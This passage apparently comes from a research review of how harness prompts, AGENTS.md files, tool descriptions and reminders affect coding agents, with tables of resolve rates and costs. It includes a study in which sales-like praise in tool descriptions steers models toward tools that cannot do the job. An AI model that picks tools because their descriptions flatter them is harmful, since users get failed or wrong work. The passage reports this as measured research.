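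*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's obedience to the system prompt doesn't predict very well whether it will keep to its goal. The study used a simulated stock-trading job instead of coding. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt when a user message contradicted it, and they also kept to their goal under pressure. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt next most often but strayed from its goal in several other settings, while models that followed it less often strayed less. Most of the newer models resisted persuasion well, but several of them strayed when they took over a session in which a weaker model had already abandoned the goal.

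### Harness prompts against the task

A harness's system prompt can also contradict the task, because its makers write it before they know the task. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026, *MultiVerse*) came across this while building a general benchmark for tool use. The tasks are office and household errands, such as rearranging a dinner by email, in simulated versions of 35 services. The researchers ran 12 models in a simple loop of their own and in four existing harnesses: Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and OpenClaw.

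The researchers' own instructions depend on the type of task. In single-turn tasks, the agent must act independently and never ask for clarification or confirmation. In multi-turn tasks, it must ask the user for any information the apps don't contain. In the four existing harnesses, these instructions are in the first user message, below the harness's own system prompt. The table shows some of the clashes the researchers list.

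| Harness | Its prompt | Requirement of the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, for Gemini models | Confirm with the user before significant actions beyond the request | Never ask for confirmation (single-turn) |
| OpenCode, for Kimi models | Ask the user if anything is unclear | Never ask for clarification (single-turn) |
| OpenHands | Confirm before changes that could break existing behaviour | Never ask for confirmation (single-turn) |
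| OpenClaw | Ask before sending emails or public posts | Never ask for confirmation (single-turn) |
| Hermes | Don't stop after a plan or a single command | Ask for information that the apps lack (multi-turn) |
| OpenCode, for GLM and DeepSeek models | Answer in fewer than four lines, with no summary of actions | Include a summary, in some tasks |

Most of these clauses make sense for the work they were written for. For example, a coding agent should probably check with someone before it breaks existing behaviour. The clauses become a problem when the user wants the agent to finish without asking questions.

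The clearest damage came from OpenCode's system prompt, which contained the actual date of the run even though each task took place on a simulated date. GPT-6 Astra sometimes relied on the actual date and then acted on the wrong day. The researchers replaced that date with the task's date in both OpenCode and Hermes. They also removed an OpenHands instruction to sign messages with a phrase such as "Written by OpenHands". In Hermes, they replaced an introduction that described the agent as running commands, because it had led models to call a terminal tool that didn't exist.

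After these corrections, the four harnesses scored on average only 0.05 percentage points below the simple loop. That average excludes the harm from the conflicts the researchers had already fixed, and it combines large gains and losses. On multi-turn tasks, for example, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7.

In every harness, agents often failed to consult the user. Across all harnesses, 29.5% of attempts at multi-turn tasks ended without the agent doing so. Of those attempts, 4.7% succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied. For Opus 4.6, the share without a reply was 30.3% in the simple loop and 42.7% in OpenHands.

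The OpenHands prompt tells the model to confirm certain things with the user, so one would expect the opposite result. A clause whose wording contradicts the task may therefore have little effect, or the rest of the harness may outweigh it. The harnesses also differ in how they present tools and how they shorten long conversations, and Yang and colleagues didn't test the clauses one at a time.

OpenClaw's prompt fits the behaviour better, because it tells the model to search before asking and to "come back with answers, not questions". On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw made more than 150 tool calls in search of information that only the user had. In the simple loop, it asked the user and got the answer. OpenClaw also makes the model reach its tools through a shell, which may add calls. Running the same task without these instructions would show how much of the searching they caused.

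## Trials of whether project instruction files improve results

Agents follow project instruction files fairly well, even outdated ones, but that doesn't mean the files improve their work. An agent may use the right package manager, run the right tests, and still not fix the bug. To test whether the files help, researchers give agents the same tasks with and without a file. They usually compare the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's code passes the benchmark's tests.

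### What developers put in the files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 open-source repositories for *Agent READMEs* (2025). The median file had 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and about 336 for Codex. Two researchers labelled the contents of a sample of 332 files, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows the six most common subjects and three of the rarer ones.

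| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as the use of Git | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

In these files, developers mostly explain how to build, test and extend the software, and seldom mention how secure or fast it has to be. They also add instructions more often than they delete them. In a sample of 100 later commits to the files, 66 added instructions and at most 19 deleted any.

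A later census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), sorted statements by kind instead of subject. In an average repository, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other documents. An agent can usually work out the architecture from the code and can often find the test command in a README or a configuration file, but it is less likely to guess a rule that the code doesn't reflect.

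### Four agents with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of instruction files written by developers. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of real issues from popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so they also built CTXBENCH, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written one. An agent drafted the task descriptions and tests from changes the projects had merged, and the researchers reviewed them.

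There were three conditions: no file, a file the agent generated using the command its maker recommends, and the developers' file (only on CTXBENCH). Each cell below gives the resolve rate, average number of steps, and average cost per task.

| Benchmark and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9%, 54.4, $1.30 | 58.7%, 57.2, $1.51 | – |
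| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | 56.6%, 12.5, $0.32 | 54.4%, 12.7, $0.43 | – |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7%, 40.9, $0.18 | 47.6%, 45.2, $0.22 | – |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1%, 29.7, $0.12 | 32.4%, 32.2, $0.13 | – |
| CTXBENCH, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, 40.7, $1.15 | 65.2%, 46.5, $1.33 | 70.3%, 45.3, $1.30 |
| CTXBENCH, GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, 12.1, $0.38 | 68.1%, 13.1, $0.57 | 68.1%, 13.6, $0.54 |
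| CTXBENCH, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, 40.6, $0.18 | 50.7%, 46.9, $0.20 | 55.8%, 46.6, $0.19 |
| CTXBENCH, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, 31.5, $0.13 | 47.1%, 34.2, $0.15 | 53.6%, 32.8, $0.15 |

Neither generated files nor developers' files changed the resolve rate significantly. Averaged over the four agents, generated files lowered it by about half a point on SWE-bench (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37). Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The resolve rate was about 4 points higher with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038), but this difference wouldn't be significant after correcting for the four comparisons.

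The extra cost is much better established. Generated files raised the cost of tasks by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The increases in cost and steps were all significant.

Each agent attempted each task only once, and every CTXBENCH percentage in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so a good file may still help a little. The 8-point gain for Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest of the four models, could be real or due to chance.

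### More testing, but no more solved tasks

The files affected how the agents worked. When a file named uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't name it. Part of this difference probably arises because developers are more likely to mention uv if their project uses it. But on the same tasks, agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more project-specific tools than agents without one.

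An overview is meant partly to help the agent find the right code sooner. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first opened or edited a file that the real fix had changed. Neither kind of instruction file reduced this number by much. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer, because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already included it in the request.

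More testing probably didn't help because the agent can only run the tests it has. The project's existing tests show whether a change breaks something that used to work, but the benchmark's tests check the new behaviour, which the agent can test only by writing its own tests. If the agent has misunderstood the request, those tests will contain the same misunderstanding, and running them more often won't reveal it.

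A follow-up with GPT-5.2 fits this explanation. When the researchers removed the advice on testing from the generated files, the average cost fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBENCH and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench. The resolve rate didn't change significantly on either benchmark.

### How large an effect could still be there

A trial that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to put a limit on how large a file's effect could be. The trial used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. Agents got no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages they could open when needed. Three attempts per task and condition gave 288 scored runs.

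| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

An ordinary significance test can only find evidence of a difference. If it finds none, the two conditions may be equally good, or the data may be too noisy to tell. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 percentage points, and calculates the range of true differences compatible with the data. If that whole range lies between −10 and +10, the researcher can treat the conditions as equivalent for that purpose. For example, a range from −4 to +7 would rule out a 10-point benefit but not a 5-point one.

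Khatri's ranges stayed within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Gloaguen and colleagues measured a 2.4-point gain with developers' files, which is within both limits, so the two trials' results on success rates are compatible.

The limits are less reliable than they look. Agents either always passed or always failed most of the tasks, regardless of the file. These tasks may be too easy or too hard for any file to make a difference, but they make the results look stable. Khatri calculates that a trial of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore calls the limits descriptive.

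The four tasks that Codex sometimes passed and sometimes failed are more informative, but there are very few of them. Codex passed 7 of 12 attempts at these tasks without a file and 5 of 12 with each kind of added text.

### Missing skill where Khatri looked for missing knowledge

Khatri examined four near misses, in which the agent's code failed one to four of the benchmark's tests, and found none that more facts about the repository would have fixed. Instruction files should help most on such tasks if they work by supplying facts that the agent lacks. In one near miss, the agent built a whole optimisation for a compiler but introduced a bug. In another, it knew from the code which arguments to reject but connected the check incorrectly.

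Khatri then ran two of the near misses again with both agents, 36 runs in total. Codex failed all 18 of its runs, and Claude Code failed one of the tasks every time. On the other task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts without a file, one of three with the full AGENTS.md and none of three with the wiki pages. The files didn't raise the pass rate in these runs, but three attempts per condition are far too few to show that they did harm.

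This sorting does not cleanly separate skill from knowledge. On the task that Claude Code sometimes passed, the solution was supposed to renew login tokens before they expired, but the agent instead retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor choice of design. An instruction such as "renew tokens before they expire" would have specified the design, but the maintainers would have had to anticipate the task to write it, and a general instruction file seldom contains the specific detail a task depends on.

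One file did contain a fact that changed how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without any added text and 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, and Codex took about as long with or without the file. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent would otherwise have to run the tests to find out how slow they are.

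### Trials that found faster or more successful agents

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that Codex finished tasks faster when it had the project's AGENTS.md. They had Codex, with the model gpt-5.2-codex, recreate 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, each with and without the file. With the file, the median time fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. Both differences were significant.

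The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct. They compared the output for 50 tasks with the original pull requests, but only to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, so a run that skipped a necessary check would count as an improvement. They suspect that the agent needed to explore less with the files, but they didn't analyse what it did.

This result doesn't contradict the finding that files leave success rates unchanged, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success rates. Their results on effort are harder to reconcile with those of Gloaguen and colleagues. Lulla and colleagues chose only pull requests with at most 100 changed lines, and only repositories whose files covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. They also measured running time and output tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured steps and total cost. Median total tokens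 hardly changed in the trial by Lulla and colleagues. Khatri suggests that the time savings come from the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, which seems unlikely because a longer prompt should make a run slower.

A benefit in success comes from Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*. Their method improves a generated file through trial and error:

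1. A model invents ten small bug-fixing tasks for the repository.
2. It tries to solve each one using the current file.
3. It judges the attempts and suggests changes to the file.
4. A script applies up to five changes and keeps the file under 3,000 characters.

The method repeats these steps for three to five rounds. Shepard and Albrecht then tested the files on 500 SWE-bench tasks, with four trials per condition. The agent resolved 25.5% of tasks with no file, 28.3% with the initial generated file and 33.0% with the refined one. The refined file did significantly better than both alternatives.

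The agent produced a usable patch for 56.2% of tasks with the refined file and 41.7% without a file. The gains were clearest on tasks where the issue named a public feature but the fix belonged in an internal module with a different name. In every condition, about 59% of usable patches were correct, with no significant differences.

This trial used a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a context window of only about 16,000 tokens. An agent that loses earlier material from its context and often finishes without a usable patch has a lot to gain from a short guide. A stronger agent can search until it finds the relevant module, which is consistent with the trial by Gloaguen and colleagues, where overviews did not speed up the agents. Nearly half of the added lines were general working procedures, such as reproducing a failure before fixing it, so part of the gain may come from better working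 methods rather than knowledge of the repository.

### Files that repeat what the repository already contains

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files didn't help because they repeated existing documentation. To test this, they generated the files as before, then deleted all other documentation and example code before the agents started work. Across the three agents they tested, the resolve rate was then on average 2.7% higher with a generated file than without one. Generated files also did better than the developers' files, which may have relied on the deleted documents.

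The gain is small, about the same size as the non-significant ones in the main trial, but it is in the direction the explanation predicts. It might also explain why some developers report large improvements, if their projects had hardly any documentation to begin with.

In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from an AGENTS.md file alone, with no code to read. The files covered every combination of five kinds of content, such as function descriptions and steps for rebuilding the library. About 13% of the libraries that GPT-5.4 rebuilt passed all the original tests, and none of Gemma 4's did. Files with more kinds of content weren't reliably better. Even when the file is the agent's only source, adding to it helps only if the additions include what the task requires.

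Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the repository doesn't already document. Anthropic also advises developers to keep these files short.

### Passing tests and following conventions

These benchmarks give little or no credit for following many of the instructions that developers write in their files. Suppose an AGENTS.md file requires a changelog entry for every user-visible change. An agent will get the same resolve rate whether or not it adds the entry, but the maintainers may send back work that lacks one.

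In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SWE-CC to measure this difference. They converted the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 rules, each with a small program that checks whether an agent followed it. In one example, an agent's patch for Django, a framework for building websites, passed all the tests but used assertTrue to check a true-or-false value, where Django's guidelines require assertIs.

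The researchers tested four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks. In one condition, the prompt told agents where to find the documentation and asked them to consult it. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. They tried to open the documents in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved some of the text in 12.6%. In the other condition, the prompt asked agents to read a local file that listed the rules. Compliance was almost 9 percentage points higher on average, and the resolve rate was less than one point lower. The table shows the share of applicable rules that agents followed in OpenHands, one of the two harnesses.

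| Subject of the rules | Location of documents only | Rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality checks | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |

The file helped most with rules that an agent can't infer from good general practice. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask, another of the projects, forbids one, so no general habit could satisfy both. The file helped little with language style because agents already followed most of those rules without it. Rules on the use of AI remained hard to follow even with the file, as in the earlier tests of disclosure and hand-off rules.

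This is close to a best case, because the file contained exactly the rules that the benchmark checked. A real AGENTS.md mixes such rules with overviews and commands. The checks are also imperfect. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of them, and 64% of all checks only approximate the rule they are meant to test.

In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with rules that their system, RepoNorm, extracted from documentation and code. On 121 tasks, these rules increased the share of project norms that three models followed by 7% to 11% in relative terms, and by 32% to 45% for contribution requirements such as changelog entries. The share of tasks that passed the functional tests rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

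In one example without the guidance, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. It wrote tests, updated the documentation in the code and passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't add a changelog entry to CHANGES.rst, which Jinja's contribution guide requires but the task description didn't mention.

Conventions can also concern how the program behaves. In Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, the existing code repairs certain malformed characters before retrying the encoding. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way to encode text in chunks but left out this repair. The patch passed all 18 functional checks, even though those characters could make the new feature fail. A rule about the repair would have prevented the bug, but a benchmark that relied on those checks would have shown no benefit from the rule.

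There is less evidence on how well agents follow these rules in everyday work. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories against the instruction files in force at the time. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. Because the commits come from real projects, the result is more realistic than a benchmark score. But the study has no comparison without the files, so agents may have done some of what the instructions asked anyway.

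## Experiments on tool descriptions and reminders

A tool description covers one tool, while a project instruction file covers a whole repository. When a description conflicts with a project file or user message, the model usually follows the file or message. The description can still affect whether the model picks the tool, which arguments it fills in, and what it treats as permitted.

Suppose a coding agent has a tool called search_files, which takes a query and a path. Here are two invented descriptions of it.

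| | Poor description | Improved description |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Searches files." | "Finds lines in the project's text files that match a pattern. Returns each line with its file path and line number." |
| When to use it | – | "Use it to find where the code defines or uses something. To find a file by name, use list_files." |
| Arguments | – | "query is a regular expression, not a question. path is a folder relative to the project root." |
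| Limits | – | "Returns the first 100 matches and skips files over 10 MB." |
| Permission | – | "Only reads files, so you don't need to ask the user first." |

If a user asks where the program calculates late fees, an agent with the poor description can't tell whether the tool searches file names or file contents. It might send the query "late fee calculation", get no matches, and wrongly conclude that the program has no such function. Or it might skip the tool and write a shell command instead. With the improved description, the agent has good reason to send a pattern such as "late_fee". If exactly 100 matches come back, it can tell there may be more.

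The line about permission changes only what the agent attempts. The harness's settings determine whether a call runs, so the harness may still ask the user for permission.

### Defects in real tool descriptions

Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server offers a set of tools. The harness gets each tool's name, description and schema (the names and types of its arguments) from the server and includes them in its request to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server and returns the result. The server's author writes the descriptions, so a harness can send text that the harness's developers have never read.

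Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, checked the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. Three language models scored six aspects of each description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Missing or vague limitations | 89.8% |
| Missing or vague guidance on when and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
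| Poorly explained arguments | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56.0% |

At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions. For example, the whole description of PayPal's tool for creating invoices is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The 23 servers from official organisations didn't score significantly better than the 80 from the open-source community.

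The researchers illustrate the harm with a Yahoo Finance tool whose description mentions "start and end" but doesn't name the date arguments or specify their format. When a user asks about one month, the model may use a vaguer argument instead and fetch several years of prices.

The 97.1% figure is high in large part because the rubric is strict. It counts a description without a good example as defective, though leaving out examples made no significant difference in the study's later tests. The model also gets argument names and types from the schema, whatever the description contains. The 56% with an unclear purpose are more worrying, because the model then has little besides the tool's name to work out what the tool is for.

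### What fuller descriptions changed

Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, such as finance, maps and managing code repositories. They ran the tools to collect real examples and limits for the new descriptions. The four models they tested all date from 2025.

| Model | Success, original text | Success, fuller text | Average steps, original text | Average steps, fuller text |
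|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67%. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and area, and fell in 4.

For three of the models, though, the "original" figures are the benchmark's published averages, not results from new runs. Only Qwen3-Next ran with both sets of descriptions, and its new set was a reduced version without examples or explanations of the arguments. Its success rate rose significantly (p = 0.02), but its average number of steps fell. The paper also reports that 74% of its tasks took more steps, which fits a lower average only if some long runs became much shorter. The best-controlled comparison therefore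 supports the gain in success but not the rise in average steps.

The four regressions are also weaker evidence than they look. Three are losses of one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 of 55 web-search tasks instead of 15, but the researchers had replaced the benchmark's search server, which could explain the loss.

The researchers tested shorter versions of the new descriptions to find out which parts mattered. On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original descriptions and 57.5% with the full new ones. It did best, at 67.5%, when the descriptions included only the tool's purpose and usage guidelines. With only the purpose and the explanations of arguments, it succeeded 40% of the time, the same as with the originals. On the map tasks, the full descriptions worked best, and no combination was best in every case.

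The guidelines for the stock-price tool included the useful fact that the end date should be a day later than one would expect. But the limitations GPT-4.1 mini wrote for the same tool included a puzzling remark about a contradiction that "requires disambiguation", so a model that rewrites descriptions can introduce new defects. GPT-4.1 mini was also one of the three judges, which makes the near-perfect scores for its own text weak evidence of quality.

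### Praise and tool choice

Hasan and colleagues changed many things about each description at once, so Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026) changed one thing at a time to see how it affected which tool a model picked. The main experiments used GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, two small OpenAI models from early 2026. In each trial, the model received a request and two tools, and had to call exactly one. Both descriptions gave the same core account of what the tool did, but one might also contain praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Every pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for the first tool couldn't produce the result.

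Combining four kinds of praise in a tool's description made nano pick the tool 44 percentage points more often and mini 43 points more often. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped only about as much as a single superlative.

Praise could also lead a model to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. In a typical case, the file was 300 MB and the tool accepted at most 5 MB. But neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. The models may have failed to compare the numbers, since the worst cases involved a unit conversion or a limit that was only slightly too small.

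The order of the list mattered even more than praise. When the two descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was 72 percentage points higher than the second's in both models.

An earlier, exploratory experiment covered more models. DeepSeek-V3 (from late 2024) chose a tool with a sales-heavy description over one with a neutral description in 95% of trials, o4-mini (April 2025) in 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026) in 68%. The sales-heavy description was also longer and mentioned the tool's abilities, so praise alone may not explain the result. Claude didn't respond to any single kind of praise, and it preferred the second tool in the list to the first.

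These trials differ from a coding agent's usual work, because an agent rarely has to choose between two nearly identical tools. The closest match is probably an MCP server whose search tool overlaps with the built-in one. Larger and newer models may be harder to influence.

Listing a tool's limits in separate fields, with no sales text, worked better than warning the model. On requests with a numeric limit, this format raised nano's share of correct picks from 49% to 88%. A system-prompt warning about commercial partners noticeably changed the choices of only one of five models, Claude.

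### Switching planning and tools on and off

Coding agents use tool descriptions alongside a system prompt and reminders. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own harness and varied its planning, its set of tools, and how it shortens long conversations. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 on SWE-bench Verified (500 GitHub issues) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks).

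Shortening conversations helped mainly by stopping runs from failing when they outgrew the context window. On SWE-bench, it raised the success rate by 35.7 points on average with a window of 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points with 128,000.

The planning component is much closer to an instruction. It has four parts:

- A section of the system prompt covers tasks of about three steps or more: "your FIRST action MUST be to call `update_plan`". The model must keep exactly one step in progress and mark each step as completed once it is done.
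- A reminder in the first turn begins "You have not created a plan yet" and orders the model to make one before any other action.
- A reminder before each later turn contains the current plan and repeats the rules for updating it. The harness replaces this text each time, so copies don't accumulate.
- The update_plan tool has a description of its own.

The researchers removed all four parts together. In a separate test, they kept planning but removed the tools for reading, editing and searching files, which left the model with bash, the shell tool, for general work. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task. An asterisk marks success rates that differ significantly from the full harness's rate.

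| Benchmark and model | Full harness | No planning | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Nemotron 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%*, $0.02 | 10.2%*, $0.03 |
| SWE-bench, Nemotron 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| SWE-bench, Nemotron 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%*, $1.11 |
| SWE-bench, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%*, $1.72 |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 30B | 13.5%, $0.14 | 9.0%, $0.08 | 3.4%*, $0.02 |
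| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 120B | 28.1%, $0.28 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 550B | 44.9%, $2.43 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Terminal-Bench, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.1%, $2.22 | 39.3%, $3.71 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate on SWE-bench. Without planning, half of that model's runs ended within five turns. Planning also cut the share of its runs that ended without any edit from 69% to 28%. For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost on SWE-bench by about 30%, mostly because they checked less after an edit. Their success rates were slightly lower with planning, but the differences weren't significant.

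This is good evidence that planning text affects when an agent stops. It doesn't show which part was responsible, because the researchers didn't test the reminders without the system-prompt section or the tool. The harness has another reminder for agents that get stuck, which tells the model to "STOP" after five identical failing calls, but it was on in every condition, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect.

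### Why the tool result is hard to interpret

The bash-only test changed the instructions as well as the tools. In the full harness, the system prompt names the file tools and tells the model to explore the project with them, and the description of bash advises using those tools for reading and searching instead. In the bash-only version, the prompt no longer mentions the file tools, and the description calls bash "your ONLY tool for touching the codebase". Edits through bash also bypass the harness's check that the model has read a file before changing it and its automatic search for errors afterwards.

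Nemotron 550B's cost on SWE-bench fell by 53% when bash was its only tool. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because one shell command can do the work of several tool calls. It could also be because the prompt no longer steered the model towards many small steps. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the effect of the whole interface. A cleaner test of the instructions would leave every tool in place and delete only the sentences that recommend the file tools.

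Tool descriptions did little to override the smallest model's training. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after it tried to call tools that weren't there, even though the prompt and the description both made clear that it had to use the shell. Other models also work much better with some tools than with others. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Grok-4.20 did badly with one tool for both viewing and editing files, and better with a separate tool for each.

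Agents may also ignore an available tool. When Fan and colleagues' harness removed old tool output, it could leave a note about recall_event, a tool for getting the text back. In 36 of the 64 settings with this tool, the agent never called it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment. The agent had a memory store containing four notes relevant to the task, along with tools and guidance for looking them up, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness inserted notes into the conversation, the agent used them.

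### Tests of reminders

System reminders also insert text directly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose developers found that instructions given at the start of a session lost their effect as the conversation grew. OpenDev therefore inserts a short message just before the agent is likely to make a mistake, such as finishing too early. In early experiments, reminders in the user role produced "noticeably higher" compliance than reminders in the system role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava similarly found that models followed a policy less often when it was a real system message.

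*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders by running Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, twice on each of 200 coding tasks. In one of the two runs, a separate mechanism examined every tool result and decided whether to insert a reminder before the next action. With this mechanism, the agent made fewer errors in all four categories the researchers counted, which included mishandling an error message and changing code without enough evidence.

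The mechanism chose advice for these reminders to suit the latest tool result, so they did more than repeat a standing instruction. That advice may explain the improvement, and the comparison doesn't show whether repetition alone would help. Luo and colleagues also report a fall from 446 errors to 222, but that result comes from a model that worked without reminders after they had retrained it to act as if it had received them.

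*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) found that plain repetition made no measurable difference to the number of tasks solved. A helper agent explored the code, and the harness included its latest finding in every request to the agent writing the code. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model solved 47 of 98 tasks with this reminder and 48 without it. About a fifth of repeated runs ended differently from the first attempt, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The reminder repeated a finding about the code, and repeating a rule might work differently.

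*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test in long, real sessions. The researchers collected 57 sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied a conversation at various points and put questions to the copy, which left the original session undisturbed. They also compared 23 models on one session, scoring how closely each model's answers kept to the usual assistant tone on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores of 17 models fell by at least 0.3 points. Inserting a single exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed an example of the right format restored the tone in nearly every model they tested.

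However, their placebo tests suggest that inserting an exchange may reset the tone regardless of what it contains. The loss of tone often appeared early and didn't grow steadily, so it offers little support for the idea that instructions gradually fade. It also didn't necessarily hurt the work. When models continued the same coding task, the long history made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful details. Keeping a tone is different from obeying a specific rule, though, and compliance with rules did fall over time in McMillan's experiment and for most models in OctoBench.

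Other experiments combine reminders with further changes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests a combination of reminders after tool results and a template for asking a human for help. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) switches off five signals at once, including a reminder to save work, in an agent that operates a desktop computer.

No test found so far isolates the effect of a reminder in a long coding session and measures both obedience and code quality. This applies to reminders that repeat a standing instruction and to those that carry a rule of their own, such as Claude Code's reminder about malware. ContextEcho's method of copying sessions would suit such a test. Researchers could continue one copy of a session with the reminder, another with unrelated text of the same length and a third with nothing added, and repeat each many times to average out variation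 between runs.

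## Tests that change the harness text and keep the model

Makers of coding agents revise their harnesses constantly, and sometimes release a new prompt together with a new model. To isolate the effect of a harness change, developers have to run the same model with the old and new harnesses. A few researchers and companies have done this with products that people use for real work. Most of them changed more than the wording, though, so the results often can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

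### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

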